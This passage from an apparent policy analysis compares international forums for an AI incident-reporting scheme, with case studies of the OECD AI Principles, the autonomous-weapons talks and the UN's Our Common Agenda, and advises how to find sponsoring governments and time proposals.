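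| UNESCO | Ethics of AI | China; the United States has given notice to leave at the end of 2026 | Majority vote for a recommendation; usually consensus | Two years for its AI recommendation | Recommendations |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, including its AI treaty | The United States signed the treaty as a non-member; China took no part | Two-thirds majority to adopt a treaty; drafters seek consensus | About two years for the AI treaty | Treaties that bind the states that ratify them |
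| G7 | Whatever its leaders choose | United States only | Consensus | Five months for its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers | Political promises |
| G20 | Whatever its leaders choose | Both | Consensus | One summit a year | Political promises |
| AI summit series | Whatever the host chooses | Both may attend | The host drafts, and each government decides whether to endorse | Every six to 12 months | Political promises |

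The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that could oblige every country to exchange incident reports. It did something comparable in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto such a resolution.

The G7, the G20 and the AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so someone else has to run whatever the leaders agree on. This arrangement is precarious. For example, under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, AI developers publish reports on how they manage risk, and the OECD runs the reporting system. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that G7 governments updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but their leaders did not mention the process in the texts of the Évian summit a month later. The leaders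 did discuss incident sharing at Évian, which is a weak but encouraging sign for the proposal.

The countries that sign an AI summit's declaration vary with its text. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the declaration of the February 2025 summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The United States did sign at the New Delhi summit a year later. An adviser can't count on a particular government's signature until its leaders have seen the final draft.

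### One central body or many

Several of these bodies could take up incident reporting at once, and some researchers would prefer a single institution for AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines that option using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

One argument for centralisation is that a single body can have more power. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. Governments can also work against themselves when authority is split among several bodies. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, they encouraged the use of HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and took decades to correct this. A single body also takes fewer staff to follow. A ministry with two people working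 on AI cannot follow eight forums, and neither can most charities.

However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives companies a single place to lobby, and if it fails publicly, governments may be unwilling to try again. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed institution could be worse than none because it would stand in the way of better ones.

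They also describe a conflict between how many states join an agreement and how strict its terms are. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, and the other parties kept the weaker text.

With many bodies available, governments can also move a proposal from one to another. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States vetoed it in the G7, its sponsors took the idea to the OECD, and it began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a member. The move saved the proposal, though in a form the United States could accept. More often, switching bodies has served powerful countries. For example, rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property out of a UN body where developing countries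 were pressing their case, and eventually into the WTO, despite those countries' protests.

Cihon and colleagues recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps, rather than choosing between the two models. Six years later there is some evidence on each point, and it is mixed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion, mostly without naming speakers. Participants saw different forums converging on the same list of AI risks, partly because people in all of them were reading the International AI Safety Report and the Panel's report. But the two leading AI powers are also building groups of their own. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories.

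In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue for a UN-centred system, on the grounds that fragmentation leaves cross-border risks to national rules that can't contain them. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, and their contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, so the report is also a guide to what Chinese institutions may accept. Its figures on AI incidents, which rise from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, come from the OECD's incident monitor, which relies on news reports, so part of the rise may be due to journalists paying more attention. China does not belong to the OECD, yet Chinese experts already use its data. A small group can therefore set a technical standard that outsiders adopt, even if they would never let that group make rules for them.

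For incident reporting, this suggests a compromise in which a small group of experts designs the form and a body with universal membership asks governments to use it.

### How the talks on autonomous weapons stalled

The longest-running UN negotiation on AI concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013, Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council, wanted governments to suspend work on them. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Heyns feared such weapons could target civilians and so breach the laws of war. The Council can adopt resolutions by majority, but it has no authority over weapons. Within a year, the subject had moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

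That convention was a sensible forum for it. Its parties include the main military powers, their delegations have weapons experts, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. However, the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose that each of *n* governments has a probability *p* of objecting to a text, independently of the others. The probability that nobody objects is

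(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each government independently has a 1% chance of objecting, a group of seven reaches consensus 93% of the time, and a group of 128, the number of countries in the weapons talks, does so 28% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments bargain and follow allies. They also leave out the worst case, in which one government is certain to object and the size of the group makes no difference. Under a two-thirds rule with all 128 voting, 43 governments would have to vote against a text to stop it.

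A veto also shapes texts that do pass. Negotiators who know that one party will object to "prohibit" may not propose the word, and the draft moves towards what the least willing government will accept. Governments with private doubts can stay quiet and let another government take the blame for objecting.

The parties met again in Geneva in November 2026, shortly before António Guterres's deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Activists cited in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) said most countries supported work towards a treaty. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed the United States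 as well as Russia.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, largely agreed with the meeting's critics, saying that "diplomats are very slow." The outcome kept the military powers in the talks, but they have been in the talks since 2014, while armies have continued to develop the weapons.

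### What a General Assembly vote gains and loses

Supporters of a treaty could take the question to the General Assembly, where no government has a veto. They have already begun to do so. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and governments held consultations in New York the following May. A vote there would include more than 60 UN members that are not parties to the weapons convention. It would also put every government's position on record, making it harder for governments to conceal their own opposition behind Russia's.

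The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was adopted through such a move. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Within a week its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The vote overcame the three governments' opposition but left several of the largest arms exporters outside the treaty. Russia and China abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. China joined in 2020.

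Campaigners against landmines left the UN process and obtained a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and since 2025 five European countries that border Russia have pulled out. Cihon and colleagues thought the same strategy could be used for autonomous weapons, with the same risk that the states with the most weapons would ignore the agreement.

Incident reporting should suffer less from absent states than disarmament does, because a country that reports an AI incident loses little if its rival reports nothing, while a country that gives up a weapon may fear a rival that keeps it. Companies may have more to lose, since a report can embarrass them in front of customers. A partial scheme would still be useful, but its value depends heavily on which states are missing. Without American reports, it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face if the companies had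 not published the facts themselves.

### Two voluntary coalitions

Governments that cannot get a decision from a formal body sometimes issue a joint text and invite others to sign. Two such texts appeared in the autumn of 2026, and both mention incident reporting.

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*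 points out. More governments signed in the following weeks.

The signatories want governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but do not mention near misses. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories do not specify the thresholds, and creating the institution would require a separate negotiation.

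France's president, Emmanuel Macron, then brought governments and companies together on 9 November to launch the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its first government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). All but France had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, so the new text initially added only one government. The Paris Call differed because ten companies also signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and both parties to the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

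BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but attendance is easily confused with support. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but the other lists of signatories omit it. An adviser should check the official list before telling one government that another has signed. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies, according to UN News.

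The signatories of the Paris Call promised more on incidents than the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the Paris signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut the models down.

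All this is voluntary. The French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". As a remedy, Macron has suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition of access to markets, but the signatories have not agreed to that.

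### When the United States and China stay out

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues cite from the Panel's report. A coalition that includes neither government therefore lacks the authorities with the most direct power over about nine-tenths of that capacity. Its members cannot inspect a data centre in Texas or limit what a company trains there.

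Governments have some power over what foreign companies sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that serve the European market, and a company that has to prepare incident reports for the EU could share the same lessons elsewhere with little extra work. It also helps when companies sign agreements themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted early warnings under the Paris Call, although their government has not. But they can withdraw at any time, and American law could restrict what they share with foreigners.

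Neither the United States nor China refuses all cooperation. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two months earlier, however, his administration had sent an adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue. China has its own organisation to promote and generally prefers the UN to Western-led forums. The Berliner Zeitung reported no sign of a commitment from either country at Bridgetown, two days after the weapons talks ended. The two are most likely to agree on an exchange of information that gives nobody power over anyone's models.

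Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks seeking a global agreement is a mistake. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiations will take years while companies carry on undisturbed, and that the EU and the United States could already use their existing laws, including those against hacking, to hold developers liable. He is probably right that a prosecutor could act sooner than the General Assembly. But a hospital in Bridgetown would not necessarily learn from a court case in California what to look out for. An adviser with good contacts in Brussels or Washington and time for only one effort should take his objection seriously.

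### A body for the incident-reporting proposal

The UN General Assembly is the best first choice, by a modest margin. The United States, China and Barbados are all members, the Global Dialogue gives the Assembly a current mandate on civilian AI, and no single government can veto its resolutions. A resolution could ask each government to name an office for incident reports, recommend a common format and give UN staff the task of circulating lessons. That is enough to start a scheme. The resolution would not oblige any company to report, but no other body in the table is likely to impose that obligation soon either.

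The weak point is that the United States may vote against the resolution, as it did against the Panel's members. Unlike the Panel's experts, a reporting scheme could not start work without American consent. The adviser should therefore aim for a text that the United States can at least tolerate, even if a stronger one would win a vote. The possibility of a vote is still useful, because a government that knows it cannot block a text has a reason to negotiate over it. Leaving American agencies free to decide what they pass on would help. They may soon have lessons to share, since in June Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that companies can choose to join.

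The second choice is the OECD, whose members include the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Germany. It already has an AI incident database and an expert group, and is working on a common reporting format. Its weakness is that neither China nor Barbados has a vote. But non-members can sign up to OECD recommendations, and the G20, which includes China, based its 2019 AI principles on the OECD's. Britain wants AI to be prominent when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews, so the G20 could adopt an OECD reporting format in the same way.

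The other bodies fit less well. The United States is about to leave UNESCO, the Council of Europe would probably need years for another treaty, and the G7 and the AI summits have no staff to run a scheme. The signatories of the Paris Call could help in a smaller way by testing the reporting form, because they include companies that have had incidents to report.

The adviser should decide in advance when to switch from the UN to the OECD. It would be reasonable to switch if no government has agreed to sponsor the proposal by the time UN negotiators circulate their first draft, or if American officials say they would not exchange reports through the UN in any form. Using the OECD's definitions in the UN version from the start would make the switch easier, since only the covering page and the request to governments would have to change.

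## Getting the advice to the people who draft decisions

An adviser who has chosen the General Assembly knows which governments have to agree, but still has to work out whom to approach. An idea that reaches neither the co-facilitators nor the UN staff before the first draft has to compete for space with ideas that already have supporters.

### Six routes into a draft

The table compares the usual routes. The costs are rough judgements.

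| Route | Cost to the adviser | Reach | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on an expert group | Several meetings and months of drafting, after someone has nominated or invited the adviser | The first text that officials see | Governments rewrite the text, or the adviser is one voice among 50 |
| Request from the secretariat | A short piece of work, but often years of contact beforehand | Background papers and first drafts | The official changes jobs, or governments reject what the staff propose |
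| Sponsoring government | Months of meetings with a ministry and its diplomats | The negotiation itself | The sponsor loses interest or trades the idea away, or its rivals oppose it |
| Written submission | A few days | The staff or co-chairs who summarise the submissions | It disappears into the summary |
| Public call | Weeks of collecting signatures and answering journalists | Ministers and the press in many countries | Nobody who is drafting has to respond |
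| Side event | Weeks of organising, plus travel and a room | Whoever attends | The audience already agrees, or the text is already finished |

Anyone can use the last three routes, so they are crowded. The first Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 submissions. The 400 scientists who signed the open letter of October 2026 got a public reply from the European Commission, but no government had to put their idea into a draft. The first three routes require somebody else's consent. A sponsoring government is especially valuable because only governments can insist on wording during a UN negotiation.

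A side event can reach the right people but come too late to influence the meeting it accompanies. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes one that the Initiative held in Geneva with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both co-chairs of the Global Dialogue spoke there, but the Dialogue had just ended, so what they heard could affect only the next one, in New York in 2027. The organisers had also sent written submissions months earlier. Doing both is sensible, because a submission puts the idea on file and an event gives the adviser a reason to discuss it with the people who received the submission.

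### The OECD's expert group on AI

The OECD AI Principles show how far a seat on an expert group can take an idea. The dates come mainly from the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019):

- **May 2018:** The OECD's digital policy committee, made up of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group, with a view to drafting a recommendation in 2019.
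- **24–25 September 2018:** The group met for the first time, in Paris, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.
- **February 2019:** The group finished the last of its four meetings.
- **14–15 March 2019:** The committee approved a draft recommendation that drew on the group's final document.
- **22 May 2019:** Ministers adopted it at the OECD Council.
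- **June 2019:** G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

The whole process took only 13 months, partly because governments had set the mandate and timetable before the experts met.

The OECD lists 55 members of the group. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33, business four, civil society two, trade unions two and the technical community one. The other 13 were invited experts, among them Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would receive the group's work. Because so many members were officials, that work was unlikely to surprise governments.

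A researcher could get a seat without being famous. Some governments nominated academics instead of officials. Both of Japan's members and New Zealand's only member worked at universities. Seventeen non-members also contributed to the group or its subgroups, which worked on what counts as an AI system and on the stages of a system's life. For a specialist in AI incidents, joining a subgroup on definitions could be more useful than a seat in the main group, because everything else in the text depends on the definitions.

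The experts' text changed less on its way to the ministers than advice usually does. An early outline, in slides from the OECD (2024), divided the principles into "general" ones, such as human values and transparency, and "operational" ones on matters such as design. According to Wyckoff's *AI at the OECD* (2019), the group finished with five principles for everyone involved in AI, four recommendations on national policy and one on international cooperation. The ministers adopted a text with the same structure. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that all 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

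The G20 was more selective. Its governments "supported" the five principles but only "took note" of the recommendations on what governments should do. In diplomacy, "took note" signals neither approval nor disapproval. Extending the principles to China, India and others therefore meant giving up endorsement of the recommendations, the part that called for the most government action.

Governments had already agreed in the 2019 text that systems should be robust and safe throughout their lives. In 2024, they added some of the language closest to long-term AI risk, stating that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They added it during a review that the original text had required after five years. An idea left out of the first version can therefore be added later if the text provides for a review.

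One group's success doesn't show that expert groups generally succeed. The members were writing broad, non-binding principles for governments that had asked for them, and those governments made up most of the group. A detailed duty to report near misses would have met more resistance. The published texts also don't show what any single member contributed.

The OECD has kept the arrangement. According to its *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the committee was pleased enough with the first group to approve a standing network of experts in July 2019. That network now advises a working party of government delegates, and an adviser who wants to influence the OECD's definition of an AI incident should start there.

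### "Our Common Agenda" and its advisers

The UN's attempt to plan for future generations began in September 2020, when governments marked the organisation's 75th anniversary by asking António Guterres, who heads the secretariat, for recommendations on its future. He published them a year later as *Our Common Agenda*.

His staff asked outside experts for ideas. One was Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is about existential risks, meaning those that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Ord argued in particular that "future generations" should mean more than today's young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid-19, including existential ones.

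Both points appear in *Our Common Agenda*. Guterres distinguished young people from future generations and warned of "existential" threats. He proposed several new arrangements:

- a Declaration on Future Generations and a Special Envoy to speak for them
- a Futures Laboratory to study long-term trends and the effects of policies
- a report on global risks every five years
- an Emergency Platform to bring governments together in a complex global crisis
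- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, an inactive UN body that once oversaw territories on their way to independence, as a forum for future generations
- a Global Digital Compact, which would include AI

The match between Ord's advice and the report is consistent with influence but doesn't show how much he had. One researcher said that institutes working on existential risk had been talking to UN staff for more than five years, so Ord was not the only channel. Lynch (2022), in *In short, longtermism has arrived*, reports that a team led by Volker Türk, then an adviser to Guterres, drafted the report. A UN insider told Lynch that Kim Stanley Robinson's science-fiction novel *The Ministry for the Future* inspired some contributors, but another official denied that it had influenced the main authors. UN officials also pointed out that the 1945 UN Charter already promised to protect "succeeding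 generations" from war.

Officials can adopt an adviser's term without keeping its definition. Guterres also called the ability to spread large-scale disinformation an existential risk, which stretches the term well beyond Ord's definition.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a small organisation in Geneva, then tried to help UN staff carry the proposals forward. In an internal plan from July 2022, the institute counted 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, judged 15 of them relevant to long-term governance, and gave priority to seven (SI, 2022). Its staff described their approach as "pull and push". They found out what officials needed for a proposal and wrote it for them (pull), and they used meetings, dinners and retreats to bring officials and diplomats ideas they had not asked for (push).

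The plan set a level of effort for each proposal. The institute's staff put a lot of work into an advisory board of senior figures that Guterres had set up to develop his ideas, because they expected it to shape the agenda of a later summit. They reached the board through a colleague's research fellowship at the UN University, which gave them a formal reason to supply papers and briefings. They also put a lot of work into the report on global risks. The plan called for low to medium effort on the Global Digital Compact, with a written submission and a meeting with Amandeep Singh Gill.

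In hindsight the Compact deserved more attention, since governments used it to agree on the Panel and the Global Dialogue. But the plan dates from four months before the release of ChatGPT, when few diplomats were thinking about AI. A submission that takes little work can be worth making even to a process that looks unimportant, because the process may matter later.

The plan had a more serious gap in diplomatic support. For the five proposals with detailed tasks, the column for expert input was mostly full, but the column for building diplomatic support read "TBD" every time. The staff had listed building alliances with member states among their other tasks, and they had noticed the gap, writing that "no clear country champions have stepped up yet".

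### What governments kept and dropped

The proposals then passed from UN staff to governments, which were less enthusiastic. Guterres wanted a Summit of the Future in 2023, but governments postponed it for a year. According to Lynch, the United States and other members of the Security Council blocked the plan for the Trusteeship Council because it would have meant reopening the UN Charter. Some poorer countries suspected that talk of the future was a way to distract from richer countries' failure to provide money for development and the climate.

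While governments consulted one another, Ord and three co-authors set out what the Declaration should contain in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse et al., 2023). They wanted a short text that defined future generations as everyone yet to be born and made existential risk one of four main subjects, alongside sustainability, emerging technology and long-term development. They also wanted a permanent voice for future generations at the UN, such as a Special Envoy, and a forum where countries could compare what they were doing.

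The table traces these ideas from the UN's *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the first version governments negotiated, to the *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) they adopted.

| Idea | Zero draft, March 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations are people who do not yet exist | Included | Included |
| Special Envoy | Governments "encourage" Guterres to appoint one | Governments "take note of" his proposal |
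| Forum | An annual forum or high-level meeting | One meeting, in the Assembly session that starts in September 2028 |
| Progress reports | Every year | One, for that meeting |
| Rights of future generations | Included | Replaced with their "needs and interests" and their "opportunity" to thrive |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent |

Some of the differences are not failures, because the zero draft joined its institutional options with "and/or" and its drafters never expected governments to accept all of them. The definition of "future generations" survived intact, which matters because officials often use the term to mean young people. A review meeting and a report are small gains, but they require someone at the UN to return to the subject.

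The zero draft of the Declaration, written before governments began negotiating, did not include the term "existential risk". An adviser who waited for that draft could therefore only ask for the term to be added. The proposal for a Special Envoy was weakened later, during the negotiations. By the third revision, the UN's *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments were only taking note of the proposal, and they did not strengthen it again before the summit.

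The term did remain in the Pact for the Future, the longer agreement to which the Declaration and the Global Digital Compact are annexed. Leaders wrote in its opening lines that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks" (UN, *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, 2024). The phrase is part of a general description of the world, and leaders did not assign anyone a task in connection with it. The Pact also has a section on "complex global shocks", the kind of crisis for which Guterres had proposed the Emergency Platform.

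Hale and colleagues advised keeping the Declaration short and warned against "pet issues", but the number of principles and commitments grew from 17 in the zero draft to 23 in the adopted text. Governments added the special problems of African and small island states, the return of cultural property, and the principle that richer countries carry more of the burden on climate change. The governments concerned saw these additions as a reason to sign, although the advisers saw them as a loss of focus.

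The General Assembly adopted all three texts without a vote on 22 September 2024, but the advisers' place in the process was still in dispute. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment to stress the primacy of governments and play down the role of civil society and business. The amendment failed, but some governments clearly object to the involvement of outside experts.

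Two years earlier, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, had told Lynch that the team behind *Our Common Agenda* sincerely believed in its long-term view, but he doubted that most diplomats were changing how they thought. The advisers had persuaded the people who wrote the proposals but had much less success with the people who could reject them. More work with governments might have saved the proposal for a Special Envoy, although it needed money and a new office and would have been hard to sell in any case.

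### Whether telling officials about research changes policy

Case histories cannot show whether the advice made a difference, because nobody knows what governments would have done without it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to showing this, with an experiment involving officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, more than a third of the country's total.

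They first tested whether local leaders wanted research at all by offering mayors and other officials the chance to buy the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to pay, and they changed their expectations after seeing the findings. They valued large studies more than small ones but, on average, did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

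The second experiment tested whether information changed what 1,818 municipalities did. The researchers invited a random selection of the mayors to a short session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which studies had shown to be a cheap way to get more people to pay on time. One to two years later, they asked the municipalities whether they sent such letters. Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them, an increase of about a third.

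This result is persuasive because the invitations were random. The researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, since comparing mayors who came with mayors who did not might have shown only that keen mayors run better tax offices. They then adjusted for the invited mayors who stayed away. Fewer than half of those invited came, so the average effect of an invitation was less than half the effect of attending.

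Several features of the experiment made success easier than it would be at the UN. A mayor can order reminder letters without other mayors' agreement, while a government seeking a UN decision needs the support of other member states. The letters cost little, bring in money and have no organised opponents. The evidence for them was also strong, whereas nobody has yet shown that reporting AI incidents internationally prevents harm. The study relied on municipal staff's own accounts of what they did, and it did not measure how much extra tax each town collected.

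Advisers on AI can still use the finding by looking for the part of a proposal that one official can carry out alone. A minister in Kenya or Norway could name an office next month to receive AI incident reports, without waiting for a resolution. If several governments did so, their diplomats would enter the negotiation defending something that already existed. Briefing those ministries directly is closer to what the experiment tested than briefing an ambassador who has to follow instructions.

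### Who gets access

Most of these routes are easier for people with money, good English and a passport that gets them into Geneva or New York. A retreat for diplomats costs far more than a written submission, and a researcher who cannot afford to live near the UN University cannot take up a fellowship there. Critics conclude that expert advice to intergovernmental bodies often comes from well-funded networks in rich countries.

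The cases support them. No African government had a member on the OECD's expert group, and Mexico's was the only Latin American government that did. None of the six countries outside the OECD that signed the Principles in 2019 had nominated an expert. Hale and colleagues argued that most people born this century will live in the global South, so caring about them largely means considering the South. Yet three of the four authors worked at Oxford, and the fourth ran an American think tank. The research groups that SI planned to involve were also based in rich countries. Its staff recognised the imbalance, wrote that the next hurdle was to support representatives of poorer countries, and planned to assess how well those countries were represented.

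Money makes the suspicion worse, and advisers can be ignored because of a donor they have never met. Concern for the far future had become associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with very rich donors. In late 2022, American prosecutors charged one of its best-known backers, the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. According to Lynch, UN officials hurried to say that their interest in future generations came from the UN Charter.

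One of advisers' three usual replies is to disclose who pays them. Disclosure takes little effort, lets a government judge the advice for itself, and spares a sponsor the embarrassment of learning about a donor from a newspaper. But it does nothing for people who have no part in the discussions, because a well-funded group keeps its financial advantage after it publishes its accounts.

Another reply is to write with people from the affected regions. This can change the advice itself if the co-authors join before the question is settled, rather than to approve a finished draft. For example, a Kenyan cybersecurity official might point out that a 40-field incident form is useless to a team of three. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's event asked what real inclusion requires beyond "symbolic participation", and paying co-authors for their time would be a reasonable start.

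Anyone can contribute to an open consultation, and most submissions to the Global Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, but submissions may go unread. The same participants in Geneva wanted to know how the organisers turned the submissions into an agenda. Until the UN publishes that process, a researcher in Dhaka can't tell whether a written submission had as much influence as a conversation at a dinner in New York.

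Some people would add that if safety researchers gave up their access, they would only leave more room for companies, whose employees sat on the OECD's group and now sit on the Panel. That is a fair argument against withdrawing, but not against sharing the access. The objection is partly about fairness and partly that advisers from a few cities tend to worry about the same things, so nobody in the room will catch the mistakes they share.

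### A route for the incident-reporting proposal

The advice should reach drafters mainly through a sponsoring government, since the history of *Our Common Agenda* suggests that good relations with UN staff are not enough. Costa Rica is the most promising candidate. At the Global Dialogue, its delegate asked for interoperable incident reporting. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that created the Panel and the Dialogue, so Costa Rican diplomats know the other delegations and their objections. Costa Rica also belongs to the developing countries' bloc at the UN and has been an OECD member since 2021, so it could take the proposal to the OECD if the General Assembly did not adopt it.

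The adviser should approach both the ministry in San José that deals with technology and the Costa Rican mission to the UN in New York at the same time, because the diplomats will need the ministry's instructions and the ministry may not know what is negotiable. A small mission will probably value practical help more than another report, such as a one-page answer when a larger country raises a legal objection the night before a meeting. The adviser should say at the first meeting who funds the work. A Costa Rican or other Central American specialist should be a co-author from the start, while the definition of a serious incident can still change.

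Two routes that need fewer resources can support this one. A short submission to the 2027 Global Dialogue would take a few days and give Costa Rica a public document to cite. Contributing to the OECD's work on a common reporting format would help keep the two versions of the scheme compatible. A side event is worth the expense only if it takes place before the first draft and Costa Rica hosts it, because diplomats are more likely to attend when another government invites them.

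A public call should wait. It would press the US government to take a position before its officials had seen the details, and governments find it awkward to accept an idea they have publicly rejected.

Relying on one sponsor is risky because a new minister may have other priorities, or Costa Rica may give up incident reporting in exchange for something it wants more. The adviser should look early for a second sponsor from another region. Kenya would be a good choice because it has signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Neither that call nor Costa Rica's request covers near misses, so the adviser should first ask Costa Rica and Kenya whether they would defend that part of the scheme.

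## Timing the advice

A sponsor can do little with a proposal that arrives after other governments have agreed on a text. Costa Rica and Kenya would need the incident-reporting proposal before the subjects of the next negotiation are decided, and the adviser has to work out when that will be. Some opportunities are scheduled years ahead, while others follow an accident and last a few weeks.

### Policy windows

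The usual account of these opportunities comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Between 1976 and 1979 he carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He wanted to know why officials suddenly take up an idea they have ignored for years.

Kingdon describes three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should deal with, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic. In the policy stream, specialists propose and revise solutions, whether or not anyone powerful is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of staff and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, so that somebody can attach a ready solution to a problem while politicians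 want to act. Kingdon calls the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs".

If John Kingdon is right that the chance to change a policy passes quickly, an adviser should finish a proposal before the accident that makes people want it. The chance may pass because politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem, or give up after failing to agree. It may also pass because the accident drops out of the news, the officials who cared about it leave, or nobody has a workable proposal to offer.

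Kingdon studied a single national government, whereas a UN decision depends on politics in many capitals. His theory also explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones, because a window is easiest to recognise after it has led to a decision. Asking which of the three streams is missing still helps an adviser.

### The stages of a negotiation

Most UN negotiations go through four stages. The last column shows why influence becomes more expensive as they proceed.

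| Stage | What happens | What an adviser can still obtain | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The co-facilitators and UN staff consult governments, collect submissions and choose the subjects | A new subject or a definition | Two ambassadors and a few officials |
| First draft | The co-facilitators write and circulate a "zero draft" | A paragraph, if it is ready to copy | The co-facilitators |
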